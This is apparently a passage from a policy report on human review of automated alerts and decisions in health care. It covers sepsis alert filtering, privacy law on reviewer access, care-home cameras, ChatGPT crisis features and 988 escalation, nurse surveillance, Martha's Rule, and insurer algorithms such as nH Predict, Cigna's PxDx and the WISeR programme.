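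Checking a random sample of dismissed alerts is a slow way to find these errors. In the example, only about one dismissed alert in 200 is real, so a nurse who rereads 20 a week would find about one every ten weeks. It is quicker to start with patients who came to harm. Whenever a patient has a cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer to intensive care, the hospital can check whether any model dismissed an alert about that patient in the previous day. To do this, the hospital would need to keep every dismissed alert, with the model's reason and version.

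Using the cheapest model first also makes the weakest model's mistakes the hardest to correct, because the strongest model never receives what the cheapest one discards. That may be acceptable for sorting hundreds of thousands of documents, but it makes little sense for deterioration alerts, which number only about 44 a day across all of Kaiser Permanente's hospitals. At that volume, a hospital can probably afford to have the strongest model check every alert.

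Even the strongest model can miss what nobody has written down. If the last note about the woman on the surgical ward says that she was comfortable at 22:00, several models may classify a score of 0.72 as a false alarm because they all rely on that note. A remote nurse who has doubts can phone the ward and ask someone to look at the wound. A filter should have a similar option, such as requesting new measurements within half an hour, rather than only being able to pass an alert on or dismiss it. It also needs its own timeout, so that the alert goes to the nurse unfiltered if the model hasn't returned a result within a minute.

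## Deciding what reviewers may see and whom they may tell

Everyone on an escalation path needs some information about the patient, and some of them may have to pass it on. A hospital should decide separately what a reviewer needs to see and whom the reviewer may tell outside the care team. For example, a technician repairing a bedroom camera may have to look at the picture but has no reason to describe it to anyone. A daughter may need to know that her father has fallen, but she doesn't need a video of him on the floor.

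To decide what a reviewer may see, a hospital can list the decisions the reviewer can make and the facts that would change those decisions. The nurse on the surgical ward was deciding whether to call for help, so she needed the woman's measurements, operation, drugs and wound, and any treatment the woman had refused. Notes from marriage counselling ten years earlier would not have changed her decision. Showing too little is also dangerous. A remote reviewer who sees a normal pulse but no drug list can't tell that a heart drug is holding the pulse down while the patient gets worse.

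### What the law lets reviewers see

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the main health privacy law in the United States. It covers health insurers, most health-care providers and the firms that handle patient data for them. Its *minimum necessary* rule requires them to make reasonable efforts to use, share or request only the information they need for a given purpose.

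The rule has an exception for treatment. When one provider asks another for a patient's record to treat the patient, neither has to limit it to a minimum. A hospital still needs a policy on which staff may see what, but the policy can give doctors and nurses access to the whole record if their work requires it. US law therefore does little to restrict a nurse reviewing an alert at the bedside.

The limits are tighter for a software company's staff. An engineer investigating why a score failed to update is not treating anybody, so the hospital should provide only the data needed for the repair, perhaps the times and measurements without names. The company also needs a contract setting out how it may use the data. At a remote monitoring firm, the limits depend on the employee's role. Nurses may count as treating the patient when they assess an alert, as Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses do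 within their own organisation, but sales analysts do not.

European data protection law bans the use of health data, with listed exceptions. The health-care exception allows use for diagnosis, treatment and the running of health services if the people handling the data are bound by professional secrecy or an equivalent duty. This easily covers bedside review, but the hospital may still use only the data it needs.

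A second exception, for *vital interests*, applies when using the data is necessary to protect someone's life and the patient is physically or legally unable to consent. An unconscious man without identification is a clear example. A reviewer cannot rely on the exception merely because they think a patient is making a mistake, such as when a woman who is awake and understands the question refuses to let anyone call her brother.

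The two systems differ most on consumer services. In Europe, a wellness app with no clinicians usually needs the user's explicit consent to handle health data. In the United States, HIPAA generally doesn't apply to a chatbot that people use on their own, so the limits come from consumer protection law, state law and the company's promises. HIPAA can therefore protect a message about suicidal thoughts sent to a clinic but not the same message sent to a chatbot.

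### Emergency access and the later audit

Strict access permissions can use up the time available to act. If the nurse on the surgical ward had found the woman's record locked because she had transferred from another unit, and the help desk had taken half an hour to open it, the antibiotics would have started five minutes too late.

Many hospitals provide emergency access, often called "break the glass". A nurse states a reason, the record opens immediately, and someone checks later whether she had good cause. HIPAA's Security Rule requires a procedure for accessing electronic records in an emergency and, separately, a way to record and examine system activity.

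The later check deters snooping only if somebody carries it out. If a hospital has 40 emergency openings a month and each takes ten minutes to check, one person can check them all in under seven hours. At 900 a month, checking takes 150 hours, and the hospital will probably check only a sample. A 5% random sample would have a 95% chance of missing a nurse who looked up her former husband once. Sampling works better if the hospital starts with openings where the patient is a colleague, a relative or a public figure, or where the member of staff had no shift on the patient's ward.

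A count of 900 may also mean that the ordinary permissions are too narrow. If the response nurse has to break the glass for every second alert, she needs standing access to the records of patients who set off alerts. Otherwise she will get used to typing "emergency" without thinking, and real misuse will be hard to spot among hundreds of routine entries.

### Cameras and sensors

A camera captures washing, dressing, visitors and staff at work, whereas a written record contains only what somebody chose to write down. Hospitals and care homes can reduce this exposure by showing the reviewer less of the picture or saving less of it.

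| What the reviewer gets | What it can confirm | Added delay | What the watched person gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous clear video | Position, movement and some injuries | Little, if someone is watching that screen | Privacy at all hours |
| Blurred or outline image | Whether somebody is on the floor or out of bed | A visit, or a second look at a clear image | Privacy about when they sleep, get up and have company |
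| Clip saved after a suspected fall | How the person fell and whether they hit their head | Time to save and open the clip, then a check on how they are now | Privacy in the minutes around every alarm, true or false |
| Bed or floor sensor without images | That someone has left the bed | A visit | A record of their movements |

A camera that saves only clips of falls still has to film all the time, so the resident has to trust the system to delete the rest. The software may also save nothing when a resident has a stroke in an armchair, because the resident hasn't fallen.

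False alarms make clips more intrusive because staff also see people who have not fallen. In a hypothetical care home with 40 rooms, where each camera raises one false alarm every ten days, staff would receive 1,460 such clips a year, some showing people undressed. If the software also caught 90 real falls a year, staff would see about 16 unnecessary clips for each useful one. If they saw an outline first and could dismiss 80% of the false alarms from it, they would open only 292 unnecessary clips, but would respond to each real fall perhaps 20 seconds later. In a care home, the added privacy is usually worth that delay.

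Bayen, Jacquemot and colleagues (2017), in *Reduction in Fall Rate in Dementia Managed Care Through Video Incident Review*, describe a trial at a Californian home for people with dementia. Its 43 cameras covered all the common areas and 10 of the 40 private bedrooms, and recorded 16 falls over three months in 2016. Staff used the videos to judge how serious each fall was and what had led to it, and there were fewer falls in the last month. With only 16 falls and no comparison group, chance could easily explain the drop. The case for using video to learn why someone fell is stronger, because most falls in dementia care have no witness.

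The researchers also found that people accepted the cameras well. But bedroom cameras were installed only where the resident or their family had consented, so the finding provides little evidence about those who would have refused. A relative's consent is also a weak indication of how the resident feels about a camera over the bed.

The doubts are greater on mental health wards, where patients may be held against their will and some fear being watched as part of their illness. Oxevision, one of the three nursing technologies Wells and Park examine in depth, monitors patients in their rooms on these wards with a camera. Griffiths, Saunders and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research on such monitoring in *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives in inpatient and acute mental health settings*. They found mixed views among patients and staff, and too little evidence that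 the technology makes wards safer. Without that evidence, a ward can't justify constant video on safety grounds, so it should begin with the least revealing option that would change what staff do.

Patients and staff should also know who is watching. Wells and Park's fictional nurse never learns the name or location of the virtual nurse who sends her to another room, so she can't ask what the virtual nurse saw, and the patient can't object to a particular person seeing it. A name and call-back number on each remote alert would solve both problems and would be easy to add.

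### Whom a US provider may tell about a threat

Deciding whom a reviewer may tell is hardest when a patient seems to be in danger and refuses help. HIPAA lets a provider disclose information without the patient's consent if the provider believes in good faith that this is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat to the patient or others. The provider must also comply with other laws and professional ethics, and may tell only someone reasonably able to reduce the threat, such as the police, a relative in the house, or the person the patient has threatened.

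The rule permits disclosure but doesn't require it, although some states require therapists to act on certain threats. It also doesn't permit sharing the whole record. A clinic that asks police to check on a man at home may give his address and explain the danger, but the officers don't need to know his HIV status.

The law presumes good faith if the provider relied on its own knowledge or on a credible report from someone who appeared to know. It doesn't mention risk scores. A clinic that sends police because software rated a message at 0.9 therefore has a weaker claim to that presumption than one where a nurse has read the message and tried to phone the patient. The call also gives the patient a chance to explain.

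HIPAA's threat rule applies only to organisations that HIPAA covers. It doesn't govern an ordinary ChatGPT account, so in practice, whom reviewers may tell about a chatbot user depends largely on what the company has decided and published.

### What OpenAI and the 988 Lifeline do

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has different arrangements for adults, teenagers and threats to other people. The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, the US national crisis service, connects people with a trained counsellor by phone, text or chat.

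| Situation | Human check | Who may be told |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT user, adult, with a chosen contact | Trained reviewers assess a flagged chat | The contact |
| ChatGPT user, teenager, linked to a parent | Trained reviewers assess a flagged chat | The parent |
| ChatGPT user who may harm others | Trained reviewers, then a deeper investigation | The police |
| Person contacting 988 | The counsellor is already talking to them | Emergency services, as a last resort |

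OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for adults that began in May. A user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with that person. A small team then reviews the case. If the reviewers agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in. The message includes nothing from the chat.

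OpenAI's trusted contacts feature is a good example of separating what reviewers may see from whom they may tell, because the reviewer may need to read a painful conversation while the contact needs only a reason to call. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a conversation goes to human review for this purpose only after the user has received a warning. That is fair to the user, but someone determined to avoid help could then remove the contact.

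The arrangement is a weak escalation path. OpenAI aims to review cases in under an hour, but the contact may be asleep when the alert arrives. An account can have only one contact, so an unanswered alert cannot pass to someone else after a set time. OpenAI tells users that the feature is not an emergency service. Users must also set it up in advance. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported in September that a new user received no prompt to do so, and that the feature did not work in voice conversations. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no figures.

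OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that parents who link their account to a teenager's can change settings but cannot read the conversations. Safety alerts are on by default once the accounts are linked. Either the parent or the teenager can end the link, and the parent is notified if the teenager does. At launch, OpenAI wrote in *Introducing parental controls* that it was still deciding when to contact emergency services if a teenager's life was in immediate danger and no parent answered.

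OpenAI's published policy on notifying police is narrower. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company commits to notifying them when a conversation shows an imminent and credible risk to *other people*. ChatGPT instead directs users in danger of harming themselves to crisis lines, people they trust or emergency help. An adult who hasn't chosen a contact may therefore get good advice without anyone else learning of the danger.

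At 988, a person who can act joins much sooner. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, explains that an unanswered call generally passes from a local centre to a national backup after two minutes, and an unanswered text or chat after five. The delay gives local counsellors, who know the nearby services, a chance to answer first. Spanish-language contacts have no time limit because the backup centres work only in English, so those callers can wait indefinitely in a single queue.

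Counsellors first try to agree on a safety plan with the caller. Under the policy Drapeau (2024) describes in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, they must contact emergency services if an attempt is under way, or if someone in imminent danger still can't or won't take steps to stay safe.

### Missed emergencies

A crisis service can miss danger or recognise it too late. Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, a summary on an app maker's website, describes a test in which a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 cases about suicidal thoughts. Nelson (2026), in *ChatGPT Safety Notifications*, a post on the blog of a children's online safety company, tried repeatedly to trigger a parental alert from a linked teenage account and never received one. One person's tests can't show how often real alerts fail, but they give parents a reason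 not to be reassured by the absence of an alert.

The models have improved since some of these tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved its safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases when it was given short summaries of earlier safety concerns. OpenAI's raters gave the summaries 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. Summaries that accurate may be enough to make a chatbot more careful, but a reviewer deciding whether to alert someone's mother should be able to open the original conversation.

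Even if detection were perfect, there would still need to be enough people to review the flagged conversations. NPR estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. If 1% of them needed a five-minute human review, the reviews would take 833 hours a week, or about 28 reviewers each reading for 30 hours. At 10%, it would take nearly 280 reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. Trusted Contact needs fewer reviews because it covers only people who have set it up, but meeting its one-hour target still depends on having enough reviewers for the number of cases.

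Human services miss emergencies too. Drapeau recounts a study from 2003 and 2004 in which researchers listened in on calls to US crisis centres. Emergency services went to only 6 of 33 people who were already attempting suicide. Eight others changed their minds during the call, but in ten cases the counsellor made no attempt to send help. In response, the network wrote guidelines for handling callers in imminent danger. In a 2012 study at eight centres, emergency services went to 77% of callers with an attempt in progress. The second study relied on counsellors' own reports, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a difference that large probably reflects a real change in practice.

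### Unwanted visits and people who stay silent

Sending help more readily leads to more visits that the person did not want. Drapeau's figures cover nearly two million calls between late 2019 and 2023, at the centres that reported on imminent danger. Emergency services went out on 2.0% of all calls.

The percentage is much higher for the callers the service most needs to reach. Counsellors judged about 3.4% of calls to involve imminent danger. They sent help with the caller's agreement in a quarter of those calls, and without it in another quarter. Someone who is close to attempting suicide and is deciding whether to call therefore has about a one in four chance, rather than one in fifty, of being sent help against their will. The outcome may also have depended partly on which centre answered, since in a 2007 sample of four centres, one sent help on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%.

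In a 2023 poll of 5,052 US adults that Drapeau cites, 41% worried that calling 988 would bring the police, 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital and 23% that they would end up in jail. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024), an advocacy report based mainly on the experience of people who have sought help, calls for an end to interventions without consent. The poll doesn't measure how many people stay silent, and the report can't establish how common bad experiences are. Drapeau works for the organisation that runs 988 and had reason to stress how rare visits are, yet the same white paper reports the one-in-four figure.

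Fear of unwanted visits could deter enough people from contacting a service to cancel the visits' benefit, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 people in serious danger would contact a service each year if it never sent help without consent, and talking to a counsellor prevents 30 deaths among them. Now suppose the service sends help to a quarter of them against their wishes, which would prevent five more deaths if all 1,000 still made contact. If fear of a visit keeps one person in seven away, the service reaches 857 people and prevents 6/7 of 35 deaths, which is 30. The visits then prevent no additional deaths overall, and some people have had police at their door. Nobody knows the real figures. The calculation assumes that those who stay away find no help elsewhere, and it counts no benefit from visits except preventing deaths.

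A service can reduce both kinds of error by using responses that go further than a conversation but stop short of sending police. The counsellors in the studies Drapeau reviews sometimes arranged for callers to take themselves to hospital, for a friend to stay with them, or for a mobile crisis team to come. A written procedure could start with the person's own plan, then turn to a contact they chose earlier, then to a crisis team, and reserve emergency services for an attempt in progress or an immediate danger that nothing else can address. NPR reports that people in peer support groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside told her team they would like to choose such a contact while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, warned that people who have never spoken of their suicidal thoughts may be reluctant to choose one, because suicidal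 people often believe they are a burden.

Services also need to decide in advance what location information to collect. In Drapeau's data, when responders went out, they could not find the person in about one in seven cases. The network now routes most calls by the caller's approximate location, which is precise enough to choose a local centre but may not identify a house. Collecting exact addresses from everyone would help responders find some of these people, but it would probably frighten off some callers. A better rule is to ask for the address when the danger becomes clear and explain what it is for.

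### Timing reviews without watching individual staff

Checking whether reviews fit the time window means recording when staff open alerts and how long they take, and these records also show how each nurse works. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) reports a survey in which 65% of hospital nursing professionals said their employers tracked their behaviour. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Equitable Growth, 2026) describes a 2024 survey in which a similar share of US workers, 69%, reported some electronic monitoring, including 37% whose employers monitored their productivity. Nurses may be monitored no more than other workers, but if monitoring makes them hurry, patients can be harmed.

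*Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (The Markup, 2026) draws on interviews with seven current and former Kaiser Permanente advice-line nurses. They said managers routinely criticised calls longer than 15 minutes, call length affected their monthly scores, and AI had rated their empathy and tone of voice. Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, a nurse and union steward, stayed on the line with a suicidal man for more than an hour until police arrived, knowing the call would hurt her average. Another nurse cut short a conversation with a woman who had just learned she had terminal cancer.

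Kaiser Permanente denies using average call time to assess staff and says people oversee its tools. Seven nurses are too few to show how common the pressure is, and their union was about to negotiate a new contract in which AI was likely to be an issue. But nurses who believe long calls count against them have a reason to hurry, whether or not they are right.

This pressure also makes the measurements unreliable. If nurses think reviews should take four minutes, they will close them after four minutes. The hospital will then overestimate how many alerts its staff can handle, especially on the wards where staff feel most afraid.

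To plan staffing, a hospital needs to know how many patients waited too long and at which step. It can learn this without ranking nurses by reporting times by ward and month. It can also combine small groups, because a night shift may have only two people and its figures could identify them. It should use the median for typical review time. If 99 calls take 12 minutes each and one takes 70, the median is 12 minutes and the average is about 35 seconds higher. The workload total should still include the long call, because staff spent 70 minutes on it.

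Sometimes the hospital needs to know who did what, for example after a patient has died waiting for a response. It can keep named records, limit who may open them and log each opening, as it does with patients' records. The investigator should look at everything the nurse was dealing with at the time, because a 25-minute delay means something different if she spent it resuscitating the patient in the next bed. Staff should know these rules before the system starts, and a union contract can make them binding. In July, California legislators were considering a bill to protect doctors and nurses from retaliation when they override an automated recommendation. A nurse who expects trouble for taking an extra ten minutes is less able in practice to disagree with the software, regardless of hospital policy.

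## Adjusting the decision to the individual patient

A nurse who overrides the software often knows something about the patient that its rule leaves out. Thresholds, request forms and coverage criteria treat all patients the same way, so they are quick to apply and easy to audit. But for some patients the standard rule is wrong every time, and a reviewer can correct the error only if they learn the missing fact before the decision is made.

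### Four facts that a common rule leaves out

The times in this table are rough estimates for planning.

| What the rule misses | Adjustment | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A reading that looks abnormal is normal for this patient | A personal baseline | Readings from when the patient was well, and five minutes of a doctor's time |
| The patient has refused intensive care | A recorded care plan, shown with the alert | A half-hour conversation, repeated when the patient's health or wishes change |
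| The patient can't describe symptoms in the form's language | Another way in, such as a call with an interpreter | 15 minutes per request |
| The relevant history is in another record | A linked history | Access to the other record, and a minute's reading per request |

People with severe chronic lung disease may live with an oxygen level of about 90%. The warning score NEWS normally gives that reading three points, enough to trigger an urgent review. If nurses measure every four hours and each review takes ten minutes, reviewing one patient takes an hour of staff time a day. The current version of NEWS therefore has a second oxygen scale for some of these patients, on which 90% scores zero. A clinician has to decide which patients should be scored on it, because it would also give zero points to a dangerously low reading in someone with healthy lungs.

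A patient's baseline can also reveal danger that the common rule misses. A systolic blood pressure of 112 scores 0 on NEWS, but it is a steep drop for a man whose usual reading is 170.

If software calculates a patient's baseline from recent readings, the baseline can shift as the illness progresses and hide the decline. Suppose a patient's oxygen level is measured every six hours and falls by one point each time. Each reading is only 2.5 points below the average of the previous four, so an alert that requires a four-point drop never goes off, however far the level falls. A baseline from before the illness avoids this problem, but the hospital may not have one for a new patient.

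An existing care plan takes seconds to read. It has to list which treatments the patient still wants, because a tired doctor can mistake "no intensive care" for "no treatment". A woman who has refused a ventilator may still want antibiotics, and her alert is as urgent as anyone else's. The plan also needs a date and the name of the person who discussed it with the patient.

Language barriers are harder to fix with software. HSSIB's *Digital tools for online consultation in general practice*, a 2024 report by England's health safety investigator, found that some request forms offered translation, though not always into the language a patient needed. Some developers left translation out because they feared dangerous mistakes. Some practices told patients to have a relative fill in the form. That saves the practice time, but a patient may not want her son to read about a symptom, and a GP can't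 tell whether a controlling partner has shaped the answers. Giving four patients a day an interpreted call instead would take the practice an hour.

Linking records requires access to them, within the privacy limits already described, and time to read them. At 71 requests a day, an extra minute on each adds more than an hour a day. Linking can also prevent errors. HSSIB saw several requests that staff had pasted by hand into the wrong patient's notes.

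### A second form without the history from the first

HSSIB's report includes a case of delayed cancer diagnosis that shows how a fact can be lost between two requests. A woman went to her general practice with a skin problem she feared was cancer. The practice told her to fill in an online form, and on it she mentioned that she had had skin cancer before. Administrative staff sorted the request the next day, and a GP phoned her and made a non-urgent referral to a skin clinic, which was appropriate for the type of cancer the GP suspected.

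While she waited, the problem got worse. She sent a second form describing signs of a more aggressive cancer but did not repeat her history. The staff assumed the clinic was already following her up and sorted the request as routine. Two weeks later a GP saw her, suspected the aggressive type and referred her urgently. HSSIB's *Patient and staff concerns over GP online consultation tools* (2024) concludes that the delay may have contributed to her needing complex surgery.

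People made the sorting decision without AI. HSSIB found the case among reports of serious incidents. It did not investigate the case itself but met the local investigator, who pointed to the form's questions, how the tool displayed earlier contacts and history, and how the practice had fitted the tool into its other work. The practice was short of staff and used the form to manage its workload.

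A linked history would have shown the missing fact, a previous skin cancer, but it might not have changed the decision. It would also have shown a referral already under way, and staff had been reassured because they thought somebody else was dealing with the problem. The new information was that the problem had changed since the referral. A better safeguard would be a rule that a clinician reads any second request about the same problem on the day it arrives and checks whether the existing referral is still urgent enough. If the practice receives two such requests a day and each takes five minutes, the rule would take ten minutes a day.

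Nobody knows how often such cases happen. HSSIB found few reports of harm from online forms, but staff at the practices it visited described incidents they had never reported.

### The Oxford trial of triage with medical histories

A University of Oxford team led by the sociologist Catherine Pope is testing whether AI can automatically show staff a patient's history. The patient describes the problem in a text chat that opens from the NHS App. The system then writes a summary for the clinical team that combines the patient's answers with relevant parts of their record. The summary also includes a score, developed at Johns Hopkins University, for how complex the patient's health needs are. Patients who can't use the app can go through the chat with a trained receptionist.

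The project has £709,630 of public research money and runs from March 2026 to August 2027. It takes place at Wealden Ridge, the Sussex practice that also piloted My NHS GP, so even good results will need repeating elsewhere. The team will measure waiting times for same-day care, continuity and value for money, and ask patients and staff about their experience. The announcement doesn't mention counting the urgent patients whom the system ranks too low, the most important outcome in a case like the skin cancer one. The complexity score would be little help in such a case, because an otherwise healthy woman with one previous cancer may well score low. Recognising the urgency of her case would then depend on whether the summary included that cancer.

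Visiba, which supplies the chat, hopes the work may eventually allow some cases to be handled automatically. Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues (2026) write that a person still makes the final decision in AI-supported triage. Their paper, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation*, is the protocol for a separate evaluation due to finish in January 2027. They cite accuracy figures for digital symptom checkers that range from about 48% to 90%, depending partly on how patients describe their symptoms.

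### Asking what the patient wants after an alert

A deterioration alert can also prompt a *goals-of-care review*, in which a clinician asks what the patient hopes for and which treatments they would accept. Some patients want every possible treatment, while others would rather be kept comfortable on the ward. If the patient can't take part, the clinician looks for an earlier plan and talks to people who know the patient's wishes.

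The woman on the surgical ward received her antibiotics with 25 minutes to spare, so a half-hour conversation about her wishes beforehand would have made them five minutes late. When no plan exists, staff should start the treatments that can't wait and have the conversation at the same time. If a patient's condition is already poor on admission, it is better to have the conversation at that point, during the day and with the family present.

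The evidence that alerts improve this part of care is weak. Kaiser Permanente includes palliative care in its Advance Alert Monitor programme, and its *Real-time in-hospital alerts associated with lower patient mortality* reports that patients with alerts were less likely to die without a palliative care referral. But fewer of them died overall. Suppose half of the patients who die have no referral, with or without the programme. The fall in deaths from 20.4% to 15.8% would then cut the share of all patients who die without a referral from 10.2% to 7.9%, even though palliative care had not changed. The comparison was also observational, like the rest of that evaluation.

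A randomised trial among cancer outpatients gives stronger evidence that prompts can lead clinicians to start the conversation. Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) sent clinicians weekly lists of patients whom software had flagged as likely to die within six months, followed by text reminders. Clinicians recorded a conversation about the patient's wishes at 15.2% of visits by high-risk patients, compared with 3.6% without the prompts. Most visits still had no recorded conversation, and the result may not carry over to a ward at night, where there is less time to talk than at a clinic appointment.

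### Alarms raised by nurses, patients and families

A nurse may notice that a patient has stopped joking, and a mother knows that her son doesn't normally sleep through a blood test. A hospital can use this knowledge by letting people escalate a case without a score.

*Martha's Rule* gives patients and families in England the right to call for an urgent review by a different team if they think a patient is getting worse and the ward team isn't responding. It is named after Martha Mills, who died of sepsis in a London hospital in 2021, aged 13, after her parents' worries went unheeded. Staff can also call for a review, and they ask patients at least once a day whether they feel better or worse.

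NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) counts 13,481 calls from September 2024 to March 2026:

| Who called | Calls | Share about acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 29% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 20% |
| All | 13,481 | 32% |

Of the 4,336 calls about acute deterioration, 574 led to a transfer, for example to intensive care or a specialist ward, and 1,930 led to another change in treatment, such as fluids, antibiotics or a scan. In the other 1,832, the reviewers only gave advice. About one in five of all calls changed the treatment of a deteriorating patient. Some of the remaining calls were also useful, since more than a third of those unrelated to deterioration raised another clinical concern, such as a delayed test or a problem with medication.

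A staff call was twice as likely as a family call to be right about deterioration. But families called five times as often, so they identified more than twice as many deteriorating patients as staff did.

The demands on staff are modest. In March 2026, 216 hospital sites received 1,180 calls, an average of between five and six each. Even if each review took an hour, that would be less than six hours a month per site, far less than most AI alert systems require. Families have not overwhelmed the service so far, despite fears that they would, although more people may call as the scheme becomes better known.

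NHS England also checked whether the hospital's own early warning score would have triggered an escalation. Between June 2025 and March 2026, 2,255 of the calls about deterioration concerned patients with a score on record. In 81% of those calls, the score would not have triggered an escalation, and 69% of the patients concerned went on to have a transfer or a change in treatment. The result was much the same with scores taken at the review itself, so out-of-date scores do not explain it.

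When a score is high, the ward team usually responds and the family has no reason to call, so the calls are mostly about patients whom the score has missed. The 81% therefore does not mean that the scores miss four in five deteriorating patients. The figures also have no comparison group, and a team called by a worried family may order a blood test partly to reassure them. The figures do show that families and staff find patients who need treatment but whom the score would not have flagged, so a hospital that installs a better score should keep the telephone line.

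The line works best for patients with somebody at the bedside. When the woman on the surgical ward began to breathe faster at 01:00, no visitor would have been there to notice. The daily question can help patients who are alone. It prompted 448 of the calls about deterioration, and 80% of those led to a transfer or a change in treatment. A patient who is confused or doesn't speak English may need a nurse or interpreter to ask it properly.

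In June, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services* (2026) announced the first of two extensions of the rule. Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports that the second should cover all accident and emergency departments by March 2028.

### The Medicare rule on individual circumstances

Insurers also apply common rules to individual patients when they decide whether to pay for care. *Medicare* is US federal insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. The government pays the bills under traditional Medicare, but under Medicare Advantage it pays private insurers to provide coverage.

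Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to base each decision about medical necessity on the patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. A physician or other professional with relevant expertise must review a request before the insurer denies it on medical grounds. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, explained that an insurer may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility, but can't end payment because of that prediction alone.

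Suppose software predicts that two women with broken hips will each need 16 days of rehabilitation. On day 16, one can walk unaided, but the other has had a wound infection and can't yet stand. The prediction may have been accurate for the average patient, but an insurer that stops paying for both has ignored the second woman's circumstances.

### The disputes over nH Predict and Cigna

nH Predict is a tool of this kind. It belongs to a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, and estimates a patient's stay by comparing the patient with past cases. The health news site STAT reported in November 2023 that managers had told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. For a prediction of 17 days, that leaves a margin of about four hours, so a reviewer who found a good reason for another week would have missed the target.

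Families of patients sued that month. They allege that UnitedHealth used the tool to override doctors and that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. Most people don't appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases, so that figure can't be the tool's error rate. The health policy organisation KFF found that patients and doctors appealed about 12% of all Medicare Advantage denials in 2023, and that insurers fully or partly reversed about 82% of the denials appealed. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The increase is consistent with the families' account but doesn't establish that nH Predict caused it.

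UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict doesn't make coverage decisions. It says the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need, and that physicians decide according to Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the families' claims but let them argue that the company had broken its contract, since its plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

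The dispute over Cigna concerns how quickly its doctors signed denials. ProPublica reported in 2023 that the insurer's software, PxDx, checked whether the test or treatment in each claim was on Cigna's list of those acceptable for the diagnosis. Doctors then rejected mismatched claims in batches. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

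The reviews took 100 hours in total, at 1.2 seconds per claim. Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of about 78 doctors working full time for the two months. A doctor can't open a patient's record in 1.2 seconds, so nobody can have considered individual circumstances before denying these claims.

Cigna answers that PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI, that it speeds up payment for common, inexpensive tests, and that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care. The last point is fair for the test already done, but the patient may still receive the bill and avoid the next test. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a lawsuit over PxDx to proceed. Neither that ruling nor the one in Minnesota decided whether the insurer had acted unlawfully.

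### The WISeR programme

Traditional Medicare used to pay for most procedures without requiring advance approval. On 1 January 2026 it began requiring approval for more than a dozen procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, in a trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. Private technology companies use AI to help review the requests. The procedures, which CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, include steroid injections into the spine and electrical nerve stimulators.

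A clinician has to review every denial, but that clinician works for a company that gains from refusals. Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that the companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when it doesn't pay. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and poor quality scores also reduce its pay. The appeal rule is a weak deterrent if patients appeal as rarely as they do in Medicare Advantage, because about ten of every 100 denials would be reversed and the company would keep its share for the other 90.

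Figures from Texas suggest that human review there changes many initial decisions. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that about 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after physicians at the contractor, Cohere Health, had reviewed them. Of every 1,000 requests, physicians therefore approved about 220 of the 380 that had not been approved at first. Nobody outside has checked whether the remaining 160 refusals were correct. The AASM, the US professional body for sleep medicine, notes that critics compare the 84% with a national approval rate of 92% in Medicare Advantage. The comparison is rough because CMS chose the WISeR procedures on suspicion of overuse.

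Delay is the better documented problem. The companies are supposed to answer within three days. In February CMS told Genzeon, the contractor in New Jersey, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters by late that month. One request went unanswered for 83 days, according to records that the digital rights group EFF obtained by suing the agency. Senator Cantwell's office published figures from the University of Washington's hospitals, where approvals used to take one day for urgent requests and three for standard ones. Both were taking 15 to 20 days, so marking a request urgent no longer got it approved sooner.

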